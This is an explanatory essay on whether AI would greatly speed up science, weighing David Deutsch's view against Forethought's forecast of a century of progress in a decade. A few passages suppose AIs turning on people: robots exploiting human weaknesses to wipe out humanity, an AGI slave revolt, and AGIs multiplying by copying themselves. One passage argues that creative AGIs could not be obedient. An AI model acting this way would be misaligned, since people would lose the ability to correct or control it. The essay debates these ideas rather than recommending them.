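# Would AI make science and technology advance dramatically faster?

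## What "dramatically faster" means and what it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that would otherwise take human thought, such as proving a theorem, writing a program, or reading a scan. Researchers in many sciences already use such systems, and many of the people who build them expect later versions to do a scientist's entire job. Would science and technology then advance many times faster than they do now, or would AI amount to having more scientists like today's, with progress continuing at about the same pace?

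Well-informed people disagree about whether AI would make science dramatically faster. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that artificial minds would have no special advantage over human ones, because people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, forecasts that once AI can stand in for human researchers, a century of technological progress will probably fit into a decade. The disagreement is partly about whether artificial minds would have an advantage, and partly about how much of the time a discovery takes is spent thinking rather than waiting for cells to grow or a telescope to become available.

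### Discovery as a cycle

Research is a cycle in which someone notices a problem, proposes an answer, tests it, and keeps or rejects it. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, divides this cycle into smaller steps: reading the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, writing software, running the experiments or simulations, analysing the results, working out which claims the evidence supports, and publishing so that others can check the work. In practice, the steps don't always happen in this order. A failed experiment may reveal a flaw in its design, and an odd result may send researchers back to the literature.

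The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave this cycle its best-known defence. On an older view, scientists first collect observations with an open mind and then generalise from them, which is called induction. For example, they see a thousand white swans and conclude that all swans are white. Popper thought this was bad logic and an inaccurate description of how scientists work. However many white swans they have seen, a single black one would refute the rule, so their observations can't prove it. He also thought that nobody observes with an empty mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that scientists make observations to see whether some theory solves some problem. So the theory has to come first, as a guess. Knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, meaning that people guess and then look for errors in their guesses.

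Popper wrote the process as a formula, P1 → TT → EE → P2. A problem (P1) prompts a tentative theory (TT), and attempts at error elimination (EE) then lead to new problems (P2), usually ones that nobody could have posed before.

Criticizing a theory involves more than experiment. Popper listed four steps in testing one: check whether it contradicts itself, whether it has testable content, and whether it would improve on existing theories, then derive a prediction and compare it with the world. The first three need no experiments, so a fast enough thinker could do them quickly. The last can be slow even for a fast thinker. Einstein finished the general theory of relativity in 1915, and it predicted that starlight would bend as it passed the Sun, but Arthur Eddington could check this only during an eclipse, in 1919.

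Popper admitted that in practice one contrary result does not show that a theory is false. More tests are needed because the instrument may be faulty or the observer biased, and because scientists tend to keep a theory that has failed a test until they have a better one.

Whether theories come from generalising or from guessing affects how much AI could speed up science. If theories came out of data by a mechanical rule, more data and computing power would produce more theories, and a large speed-up would be close to automatic. If theories begin as guesses, a large speed-up depends on whether machines can guess well. Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for adjusting confidence in a hypothesis as evidence arrives, can select among existing guesses but cannot produce a new one.

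AI systems produce many hypotheses, but that may be easier than producing ones that explore new ground. DeBardeleben describes an experiment in which Pal and colleagues let a system build a network of linked concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the system was still adding concepts and finding new connections between distant ones, but the new concepts were no longer getting farther from its starting point. The experiment covered one system with one design, and a new starting point might have led it to explore new ground again.

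### AI, AGI and Deutsch's AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

Definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. Genewein and colleagues set the level at roughly that of the median human on most cognitive tasks. That is a low standard for scientific discovery, since the median human does not do research in physics, but they add that the first AGI would already exceed people at many things, as present models do. They define artificial superintelligence as a much stronger system, one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem and finishes in perhaps a tenth of the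 time. Superintelligence in this sense would do research faster by definition. The open question is whether AGI would lead to it, and in which fields.

Deutsch uses "AGI" more strictly, to mean a person, in the sense of a being that creates explanations. He considers anything less mere AI. A chess engine searches for moves that lead to a win, and programmers have improved it over the decades by restricting it ever more narrowly to that goal. An AGI could learn chess too, but it could also decline to play, drop the winning line for a more interesting one, or invent a different game, because it chooses and revises its own aims. Deutsch concludes that no fixed test could certify an AGI, because a fixed test requires someone to specify the right answer in advance.

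Deutsch and the forecasters could therefore agree on a machine's benchmark score and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. But a machine could speed up research without being an AGI by anyone's definition. Something closer to the chess engine may be enough for problems that people can state as a fixed goal with a clear criterion of success.

### How much faster is "dramatically"?

"Dramatically faster" commonly means either a tenfold rise in the rate of progress or a century's progress in a decade. The second is also ten times the normal rate, but that average must hold over the full ten years. A field that progressed at ten times its old pace for eighteen months and then stalled would meet the first measure but fall far short of the second.

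A tenfold speedup is hard to picture, so Forethought illustrates it by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. On that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, combines the two measures for biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries come at least ten times as often, which would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

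Other people set the bar lower, usually for progress in AI alone. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" about the chance of a more than threefold rise in the rate of AI progress. Anthropic's safety policy (2023) has a threshold at a doubling, or two years of AI progress in one. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant the overall progress of AI capabilities, after some readers had taken it to mean the productivity of researchers. The difference matters because a laboratory whose staff get twice as much done may get results only a little sooner if the problems are getting harder.

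There is also no agreed unit of progress for comparing, say, new theorems with new vaccines. Forethought points out that overall progress is an average, so the world could see a century's worth in a decade with no advance in medicine or high-energy physics, provided mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. The arithmetic is sound, but most people would picture something quite different on hearing "a century of progress in a decade", which is a good reason to look at fields one at a time.

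### Faster, more numerous, better

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of advantage an artificial researcher could have over a human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists them as speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. According to Bostrom's figures, the parts of a computer can run about ten million times faster than neurons. That number compares only components, and a mind built from fast parts could still be slow if each thought took enough steps. A very fast mind would also find the outside world frustratingly slow. Someone who thought at a hundred times human speed and ordered a three-day cell culture would feel as if they had waited 300 days for the result.

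A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds working together. Unlike a person, an AI system can be duplicated along with its memories, as Genewein and colleagues note, so one well-trained specialist could become a thousand without each being trained separately. Adding more minds helps most when the work can be split into parts. If the job is to find one fact online, a person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side at normal speed finish only somewhat sooner. Copies are also poor critics of one another. DeBardeleben warns that agreement among several models cannot establish that an idea is sound if they share training data and ways of failing.

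A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. This is the hardest of Bostrom's advantages to measure, since nobody knows what it would mean to multiply the quality of thought by ten, and Deutsch denies that such an advantage exists. It could also matter most, because a researcher who guesses better needs fewer tests, and tests are often the slow part of research. Bostrom thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so researchers with only the advantage of speed or of numbers might eventually build a quality superintelligence.

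### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI does make the thinking much faster. How much faster does the whole project go? A formula from computer engineering called Amdahl's law gives a first answer:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI does that work. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

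If s = 100, the work that AI can speed up goes 100 times faster. When that work is 90 per cent of a project, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of its old time, so it goes about 9 times faster. When it is only half of the project, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/100 = 0.505 of its old time, so it goes about twice as fast.

Making the AI even faster hardly helps. With infinitely fast thinking, the two speedups rise only to 10 and 2. Shrinking the part of the project that AI cannot speed up helps much more. At p = 0.99, the same hundredfold AI makes the whole project about 50 times faster. To reach the tenfold bar with s = 100, AI has to cover about 91 per cent of the original time. The disagreement over dramatic acceleration is therefore largely about which work AI cannot speed up and whether that will change.

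Human judgement may be one part of the work that AI does not speed up. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people directing AI agents, and counts in that part every decision too new for the agent to guess what its user wants. Liang thinks this explains why Amodei's estimate for biology is 5 to 10 years rather than 5 to 10 months. The model assumes that a person is steering, and Liang says it does not cover an AI that pursued its own research aims.

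Physical tests are a stronger candidate for a lasting bottleneck, because reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. DeBardeleben makes this argument while accepting much of the objection that smarter machines would also get better at choosing and checking experiments, which would shrink the bottleneck. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AI research itself, where even digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

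The effect that DeBardeleben grants is large, though, and Amdahl's law omits it because the formula holds fixed the share of work that isn't sped up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 days of thinking and five ten-day experiments run one after another. Making the thinking a hundred times faster cuts the total to 50.5 days. If better thinking also identifies the one experiment worth doing, the total drops to 10.5 days, making the project nearly ten times faster instead of about twice as fast. Forethought expects roughly this effect, arguing that if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour to designing the most useful ones.

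The formula also describes a single project, and a field can run many at once. Amodei's argument relies on this. He still doubts that anyone could get a century of biology in one year, because some experiments must be done in sequence, each with its own delay. But hundreds of these sequences might run at the same time. How much that helps depends on how often one discovery has to wait for another and whether there are enough laboratories.

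How much AI speeds up a field therefore depends heavily on the time and resources needed to test an idea, which differ enormously between fields. In pure mathematics, the problem, the proposed answer and the decisive check can all be inside a computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, removed a critical bottleneck in mathematics, and suggests that formal and theoretical subjects may speed up first for this reason. In AI research, a test uses computing power. In biology, according to Amodei, cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human trials often years. In fundamental physics, a test may need a particle accelerator that nobody has built.

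## David Deutsch's argument that artificial minds would have no special advantage

Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, expects people to build AGI one day. He thinks AGIs would be what he calls universal explainers, as humans already are, meaning they could in principle understand anything that can be understood. He thinks no mind could surpass this, so science would gain from AGIs only what it gains from having more people.

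He makes the case in the book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, and in many interviews. It has five steps:

1. Every mind creates new knowledge in the same way, by conjecture and criticism.
2. A human brain is a universal computer: with enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
3. Minds can therefore differ only in their speed, their memory and the ideas they hold.
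4. If someone builds faster hardware for artificial minds, people can use it to speed up their own thinking.
5. So AGIs would have no lasting advantage over people, and would help science only as more people help it.

The book puts the conclusion more boldly, saying there can be "no such thing as a superhuman mind as such", only faster thinking with more memory. In *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) argues at length with a reader about that passage.

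### What Deutsch grants

Deutsch agrees with much of what forecasters of rapid progress believe. In Sana's *The beginning of infinity* (2025), an episode of the podcast Strange Loop, the host Joel Hellermark asked him whether millions of AGIs building on one another's ideas would radically accelerate discovery. Deutsch said that AI will greatly increase the rate of progress if people use it sanely, as printing, computers and the internet did, and guessed that language models already let him write about twice as fast. But AGIs, he said, would be people, and he saw no reason why having them around would be any better than having humans around.

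Deutsch said that when people hear a tool increases efficiency, they imagine a gain of 20 or 50 per cent, but the gain can be arbitrarily large if the old way of doing something was a complete mistake. Someone could therefore agree with him about AGI and still expect science to advance ten times faster, if tools that aren't people can do enough of the work.

He also granted that speed matters. A pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will think ten times as much, but an astronomer who has to put up a satellite and wait three years for the data will still wait three years. Deutsch used the same point against runaway AI in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker. He said that an AI that kept improving its own hardware would need experiments too.

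Thinking can replace some experiments, though. Deutsch told the investor Naval Ravikant in *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024) that an aeronautical engineer who wonders on the drive to work whether to make wings out of paper doesn't have to build the aeroplane to find out.

### What universality shows

Deutsch's argument starts from Popper's view that theories begin as guesses and nothing guarantees that a guess is right. If so, an artificial mind also has to guess and correct its mistakes. Deutsch infers that all thinking beings must create knowledge "in fundamentally the same way".

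That may be true, but using the same method doesn't imply working at the same pace. Deutsch regards biological evolution as the only known source of knowledge besides thought, and evolution also works by producing variations and discarding most of them. Yet he told Naval that evolution is millions of times slower. It has to move in small steps, each of which must produce a living organism, while a thinker can go straight to a distant idea. Deutsch would answer that the jump from evolution to thought can't be repeated, because a mind that can think can already reach any idea. He may be right about that too, but two minds that can reach the same ideas could still differ in how long they take.

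The second step rests on the mathematician Alan Turing's discovery that a single machine, given the right program and enough memory, can do the work of any other computing machine. Engineers call such a machine universal, or Turing-complete. Deutsch's favourite example is the chip in his washing machine, which is universal because programming a general-purpose chip became cheaper than designing a special circuit. He argues that brains must be universal too, since a person can follow a Turing machine's rules by mental arithmetic, and that no known physics allows a computer that can do more. In *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), he says that if aliens turned up with better computers than ours, those computers could be better only in speed and memory.

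*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) calls it a category mistake to infer equal capability from universality. All Turing-complete computers can run the same programs in theory, but nobody thinks they are equally capable. A job that takes one computer an hour takes 114 years on a computer a million times slower. Pinker made much the same point when he said he wouldn't recommend a washing machine's chip for video games.

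This objection does not refute Deutsch, because he has always accepted that speed and memory are real differences. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch* (2022) that there are route-planning puzzles no human could solve within the age of the universe. He claims that technology can remove such differences. But the objection does show that we can infer almost nothing about the pace of discovery from universality alone.

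Universality has more to do with the quality of thought. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some truths may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replied to Patel that any special brain part needed to grasp such truths would itself be a kind of computer. He argues that an artificial device could compute the same signals and pass them to the rest of a person's brain, so that the person could have the missing thoughts. He compares believing that some things are permanently incomprehensible to believing that humans can't visit the top of Mount Olympus because gods live there.

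Carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Someone working through an alien program with pencil and paper might get every output right without knowing what the outputs meant. Deutsch would say that understanding is a program too, and that a person with enough added memory and the right background ideas could run it. This is a decent answer to Rees, but it means that the person might first need a larger memory and a long education, and by then a research team that needed neither would be well ahead.

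### Differences between people

Patel pressed Deutsch on how much people differ in what they can do. He cited a survey of adult literacy in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans fell in the lowest level, where people have trouble finding the expiry date on a driving licence or adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could create the theory of quantum computing and, if not, how everyone could be a universal explainer.

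Deutsch replied that brain damage can make a task impossible, but that a problem affecting 24 per cent of the population must lie in people's ideas and not in their brains. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of it, but will never learn because he will never want to badly enough. Deutsch said that people who struggle to get a driving licence are in effect members of another culture, and would have to learn much more than a language to join this one.

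Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch suggested that twins might share some trait, perhaps of appearance, that leads adults to unknowingly treat them alike at a crucial age. Patel thought it odd that parents could respond so reliably to a trait that researchers had never found.

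Patel made the stronger argument in this exchange. Deutsch himself holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, and one that relies on a trait nobody can name fails that standard badly. Deutsch was right that you can't tell from a correlation alone what causes it. Pinker, who takes the genetic evidence seriously, told Walker that genes may act on intelligence indirectly, for example by inclining some children to spend more time in libraries.

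The cause of the gap between an average adult and a leading physicist hardly matters for the pace of science. The gap is large and usually lasts a lifetime, whether it comes from neurons or from ideas and interests. If it comes from ideas, as Deutsch believes, his conclusion is even weaker, because ideas are software and developers can copy software. In the Sana interview he stressed that receiving knowledge is the hard part of passing it on, since learners have to guess what their teachers mean and correct their guesses. Every new university student has to do this, but a copied mind would already have the original's knowledge.

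Häggström makes a blunter version of this objection. In his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), he accused Deutsch of falling in love with his own abstractions. He argued that even if human intelligence has universal reach, people currently have plenty of shortcomings that robots might exploit to wipe out humanity. In the blog discussion, he added that Deutsch's reasoning would also prove that Häggström, as a universal explainer, cannot lose at chess to former world champion Magnus Carlsen.

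The reader Häggström was arguing with objected that Deutsch never claimed that robots couldn't defeat people, and Deutsch does allow for differences in speed and knowledge. Häggström was also writing about danger rather than the pace of discovery, but the chess example also applies well to discovery. With enough years of study, Häggström might understand every move Carlsen makes, but he would still lose a game to him tonight. Similarly, an artificial researcher could make a discovery decades before people did, even if people could follow every step of it afterwards.

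### Would people get the same hardware?

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step. Deutsch supports it by pointing out that people have used technology to think since they invented writing and tallying. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he expected ever more efficient links between people and computers, ending in add-ons for the brain.

Patel doubted that anyone could expand the brain's speed and memory so easily, with good reason, because owning a fast computer is different from thinking fast. Deutsch blurs this difference when he says in the Sana interview that a very fast AGI is simply an AGI with a fast computer, and that a human can have a fast computer too. An AGI's entire mind would run on the chip, while the human would still read, doubt and decide at the speed of neurons.

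If a computer instantly does half of a mathematician's work, Amdahl's law implies that she is only twice as fast as before. An AGI mathematician whose hardware is ten times as fast does everything ten times as fast. To match that speed, the human would have to give her computer nine-tenths of her work, and it would then be hard to say whether she or the computer was the mathematician.

To match AGIs fully, people would have to think faster, either through brain implants or by moving their minds onto computers. Deutsch only hints at when this might happen, remarking in passing that digital immortality is on the horizon for humans, "perhaps sooner than AGI". If it does come sooner, people will already have the fast hardware when AGIs arrive, and the fourth step will hold from the start.

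If AGI comes first, there will be a period when only the artificial minds are fast. AGIs that thought ten times as fast as people would do 200 years of thinking in 20 years. They could use some of that time to design brain implants, but surgeons would have to test these in living people, which is among the slowest kinds of research. Several large companies are trying to build AGI now, and nobody is close to running a human mind on a computer, so AGI coming first looks more likely than the order Deutsch suggests.

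A more basic difficulty is that Deutsch could be right that artificial minds would have no advantage over human ones, and science could still speed up enormously. Suppose the fourth step is right, and AGIs and people all end up thinking a thousand times faster. Neither would have an advantage over the other, but mathematicians would get through a thousand years of thinking in a year.

A reader commenting on Häggström's post quotes an admirer of Deutsch, who estimates that an AGI with a processor a thousand times as powerful as a human brain would be "very roughly as good as having 1000 people". The admirer gives this as a reason not to expect superintelligence. But by the same estimate, ten thousand such machines would be as good as ten million people, which would transform most fields of research even though it amounts only to "more people".

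### What a copy is worth

In the Sana interview, Hellermark asked Deutsch whether having a billion intelligences at his level would be a massive advantage. "I think having two might be an advantage," Deutsch said. He appealed to the law of comparative advantage, the economic principle that people gain from trade because they are relatively good at different things. In his argument, an exact clone of you has nothing different to offer. You would both want the same dream job and compete for it, so together you would be worth hardly more than one of you.

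This misuses the law, which explains why people gain from exchange, not how much they produce. Two identical bakers have no reason to swap loaves, but they bake twice as many as one. Deutsch is partly right about research, because a second proof of the same theorem, unlike a second loaf, is usually less useful than the first. So copies would add little if they all did the same work.

Gustav Söderström, one of the hosts interviewing Deutsch, asked whether two Deutsches thinking in parallel for a lifetime would achieve more than one. Deutsch answered that two lifetimes in a row would be good, like immortality, but that two Deutsches working in parallel would spend their lifetimes doing the same thing. He's right that consecutive lifetimes would be better, since the second could build on the first.

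Deutsch's own views about creativity make the rest of his argument hard to believe. In the conversation Walker hosted, Pinker pointed out that identical twins who grow up together correlate at only about 0.5 on many traits. Deutsch agreed with Pinker's suggestion that small differences at the start of a train of thought may grow as it goes on, and that a creative mind might reach different conclusions from identical inputs.

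Someone who runs many copies of an AI can give them different problems. Deutsch told Walker about a hypothetical machine in 1900 that has to find a way to produce as much electricity as people want. It must decide whether to work on steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy, and the eventual answer includes uranium, which nobody at the time would have listed as an option. Deutsch's point was that no one can know in advance which ideas a problem will need. That is a good reason to run many copies, because a hundred can pursue every listed option and still leave plenty to try ideas that look hopeless.

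Deutsch is persuasive about the value of differences between researchers. Copies share blind spots, at least until their separate experiences change them, so a hundred different researchers should be worth more than a hundred copies of one. But developers can also make artificial researchers that differ. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They base this on an analogy with the evolution of multicellular life and human culture, not on measurements. Still, their view shows that people can value difference as much as Deutsch does and also expect a great deal from large numbers of agents.

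### Would an AGI agree to copy itself?

Deutsch also thinks that AGIs would seldom copy themselves. In the Sana interview, he says that anyone can turn one copy of Microsoft Word into a billion, but an AGI would be a person with property, starting with the computer it runs on, because otherwise it would be a slave. To copy itself onto another computer, it would need the owner to give up that computer permanently. If it made the copy on its own computer, he told Naval, the two would each get half the memory and processing time. More digital people would mean more creativity, but "it's not going to be an explosion", because somebody has to buy hardware for each of them and the world has billions of computers, not sextillions.

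The cost of another computer may only weakly limit how fast AGIs multiply. Deutsch allows that an AGI might earn the money to buy one. If every AGI did so every six months and ran a copy of itself on the new computer, their number would double twice a year and grow about a thousandfold in five years. In reality, wages would fall as AGIs multiplied and chip factories would struggle to keep up, so this is not a forecast. Still, human populations take decades to double, and each new person needs about two decades of raising and schooling before starting a research career.

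Whether AGIs would own themselves depends on law and politics. Deutsch told Walker that forcing AGIs to work for us would be slavery, and that a slave revolt is the most plausible way for AGI to end in disaster. He guessed that people would not make that mistake. But a moral case for AGI rights does not guarantee that every company and government will respect them, and an owner who ignored them could copy its artificial researchers at will.

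Pinker argued that an AGI's goals are separate from its intelligence, so someone could set it to find a cure for a disease without giving it any desire for freedom. Deutsch replied that creativity and obedience are incompatible. He argued that if builders in 1900 had made a machine unable to think of uranium, it could never have invented nuclear power. A machine with fixed values would get stuck in the same way, because it has to keep deciding which line of research is worth pursuing. Pinker accepted the point about knowledge but asked why it should apply to goals.

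Deutsch's answer doesn't fully support his conclusion. A good researcher must be free to drop one approach and take up another, but it doesn't follow that they must be free to give up research, or must mind having copies. Evolution and upbringing gave human scientists desires beyond research, and nobody yet knows whether creativity requires such desires or merely accompanies them in people.

All of this applies only to AGIs in Deutsch's sense. Ordinary AI systems are tools like Microsoft Word, and their owners can run as many copies as their hardware allows. How much personhood would slow progress therefore depends on how much of research needs a person. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch expected machines to take over the "perspiration" phases of thinking and leave the creative part to minds. He also predicted that super-fast artificial minds would never search the internet by reading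 billions of documents creatively for meaning, because they wouldn't want to, just as humans don't. Language models now read and summarise documents on request. Deutsch could reply that they don't do it creatively, but this work used to require a person, and the more such work machines take over, the less it matters whether an AGI would agree to do it.

### Creative minds that made no progress

Deutsch argues that if creative minds were enough for rapid progress, it would have begun hundreds of thousands of years ago. Even before modern humans evolved, people made clothes and campfires. A learner can't pick up such complicated skills by copying movements. He has to guess what each action is for, such as why someone cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers dry kindling to put in it. So these people could already create explanations. Yet for hundreds of thousands of years almost nothing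 improved, and in a typical generation nobody invented anything.

Deutsch concludes that creativity evolved because it let people absorb the culture around them, not because it let them innovate. Cultural habits survive best when each generation copies them faithfully, so the cultures that lasted were the ones that suppressed new ideas, and people used their creativity to conform. In the Sana interview, he adds that people must have thought of improvements, such as a better way to build a campfire, but only very rarely.

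On this argument, AGIs alone would not be enough to speed up science. They would also need what Popper called traditions of criticism, customs that let people question accepted ideas without wrecking their society. Deutsch warns that an AGI project could fail as early human societies did. A company that trained its AGIs mainly to please their supervisors might get a million conformists.

But prehistory is no reason to expect that result. Artificial minds would start out in a world with libraries, laboratories and rival research groups, and with owners who badly want inventions. Deutsch makes a similar point at the end of his essay, where he says that the Enlightenment has happened since then and that we know better now. He also mentions rapid progress as something "we hope will happen" once artificial thinkers exist.

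The long stasis may also have had more ordinary causes. Small bands without writing can lose an invention when the few people who know it die, and they have few earlier inventions to combine. If the stock of techniques doubled every 50,000 years, nobody would have noticed the change in their lifetime. In a footnote, Deutsch accepts that larger populations make faster progress, but he says that population has never been the biggest factor, and cites ancient Athens compared with the rest of the world at the time. Athens is good evidence that culture can matter more than population size, but it is weaker evidence about the Stone Age, because the Athenians could also write and had centuries of other people's knowledge to draw on.

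The argument may even favour the forecasters. If Deutsch is right, human brains were already capable of science during the stasis, and the pace of discovery then rose enormously within a few centuries. So the pace can change by a huge factor without any improvement in the thinkers. Deutsch believes that people still waste most of their creativity, and that society could improve until the whole world was doing the sort of thing that people at Oxford University do, which he called a low bar. AGIs could start at that level. If one human in a thousand does research, ten million AGIs all doing research would add as many researchers as ten billion extra people.

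Patel suggested that research has slowed over the past 50 years because earlier scientists made the easiest discoveries. If so, each additional AGI would discover less than the one before. Deutsch blamed the slowdown on bad habits in academic life. He said that theoretical physics became rigid in the 1920s and that otherwise physicists would have invented quantum computers in the 1930s and built them in the 1960s. Nobody can test that claim. If he's right, AGIs who joined the same universities would waste their talents as people do, but AGIs who worked under better rules might make discoveries much faster than their numbers alone would lead us to expect.

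### Can anyone forecast the growth of knowledge?

Popper's argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) seems to rule out all such forecasts. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, because knowing it would mean it had already been discovered. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods.

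Deutsch adopts this idea in *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he contrasts civilisation with Russian roulette, according to extracts collected by the writer Nat Eliason. A roulette player can't tell which chamber holds the bullet but knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. We don't know even the possible outcomes for civilisation, because the knowledge that will shape them doesn't exist yet.

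One reply is that people can often predict a rate without predicting the content. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, and a journal editor can estimate how many papers will arrive without knowing what they will contain. Pinker told Walker about Philip Tetlock's finding that forecasters regularly beat pundits with grand theories when they start from figures such as the number of recent terrorist attacks and then adjust for news. Deutsch said that he would rather bet on explanations than on trends, but he conceded that extrapolating a trend is sometimes also a kind of explanatory knowledge.

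Past rates are a good guide while the process behind them stays the same, and AGI would change the process. The economist Thomas Malthus, one of Deutsch's examples of a false prophet, was forecasting rates when he predicted around 1800 that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply. He didn't need to name any future invention, but he was wrong because later inventions changed how fast farmers could produce food. A forecast that science will speed up tenfold could fail in the same way if an unforeseen discovery removed an obstacle or revealed a new one.

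Deutsch makes forecasts of his own. In the Sana interview he said that he couldn't predict humanity's future a year ahead. Moments later he said that if civilisation survives and keeps progressing for a million years, it will have spread through the galaxy but not through the cluster of galaxies ours belongs to. He didn't explain why it wouldn't have spread that far, but the reason is presumably the speed of light and the distances between galaxies. Known limits like these can bound what will happen even when nobody can guess the details.

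Deutsch's prediction that AGIs won't cause an explosion of creativity depends on what computers will cost, what AGIs will want and how societies will treat them, not on a law of physics. Future knowledge will affect all three. If Popper's argument is a reason to reject the forecast of a tenfold speed-up, it is also a reason to reject this prediction and the common-sense expectation that science will continue at about its present pace. Malthus's critics could identify his mistaken assumption about how fast food production could grow. Anyone who forecasts the pace of science can let critics do the same by stating what drives it and by how much.

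## The forecast of a century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's forecast that technological progress depends mainly on research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while AI research effort grows more than twentyfold a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total effort will grow at close to the AI rate, which is far faster than a century of progress in a decade requires. They think AI will probably reach that level within twenty years, and that the decade of rapid progress will start soon afterwards.

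### How fast research effort grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of people, working remotely, who would be needed to make the same contribution. By multiplying two trends, they estimate that this effort grows about 25-fold a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of equally capable copies that a given amount of computing power can run grows about 10-fold a year.

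The tenfold figure comes partly from prices. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022. By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall. The figure also roughly matches improvements in training. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power for the largest training runs, and better algorithms make that power about three times as effective. Better training lets a smaller, cheaper model do the same job.

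Competition also lowers prices, so they may overstate the trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying gains from better hardware (1.5), more investment (2.5) and better algorithms (3). Whether the yearly growth is 10 times or 25 times makes little difference to the argument. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people this year, it would catch up in three years at the lower rate and in just over two at the higher one.

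MacAskill and Moorhouse don't assume that current trends will last. They work out two scenarios for the decade after AI catches up:

| Growth per year | Early 2025 | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5 times | none | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
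| AI research effort | at least 25 times | 5 times | 25 times |

In the conservative scenario, AI catches up only after a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from growing, and AI doesn't set off an accelerating loop of improvements to its own software. The other trends also slow by about 30 per cent. Research effort still grows about ten-million-fold in the decade. (One passage in Forethought's text gives ten billion, but fivefold growth a year for ten years comes to about ten million, the figure in its table.) The estimate of 25-fold growth a year is also cautious, because it counts better models only as more copies of the same quality and leaves out improvements made after a model's main training, which might add another factor of three a year.

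The assumption that AI will catch up at all is shakier. If a model can't plan a long experiment, neither can a million copies of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that effective training compute grew about a million-fold between GPT-2, which was barely coherent, and GPT-4, which knew more than any one person. They expect at least another million-fold increase before training runs hit their limits. Their argument from past progress is reasonable, but nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a model to be a good scientist.

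They admitted in 2025 that the best systems struggled with long, open-ended work. AI has since improved at this. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI moved Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That task was long, but it had a clear goal, which much research lacks.

### What digital researchers could do that people can't

If AI does match human researchers, it will also have some advantages that people lack. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow with computing power:

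1. AI can take in and produce information very quickly. Today's language models can read several books in seconds.
2. More computing power lets it think faster or follow more lines of thought at once.
3. It can hold far more in working memory than a person can, and memorise large parts of the internet.
4. It can move to a better computer, or spread itself over several.
5. Its owner can copy it exactly, with everything it has learned, and can pause or restart the copies.
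6. Copies can share what they learn directly, even by averaging the changes that learning makes to their internal settings.

The last of these would change research most. If one copy learned a difficult laboratory method, the others could know it the same day. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that an AI could work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes in a row. Even Deutsch agreed that consecutive lifetimes would help.

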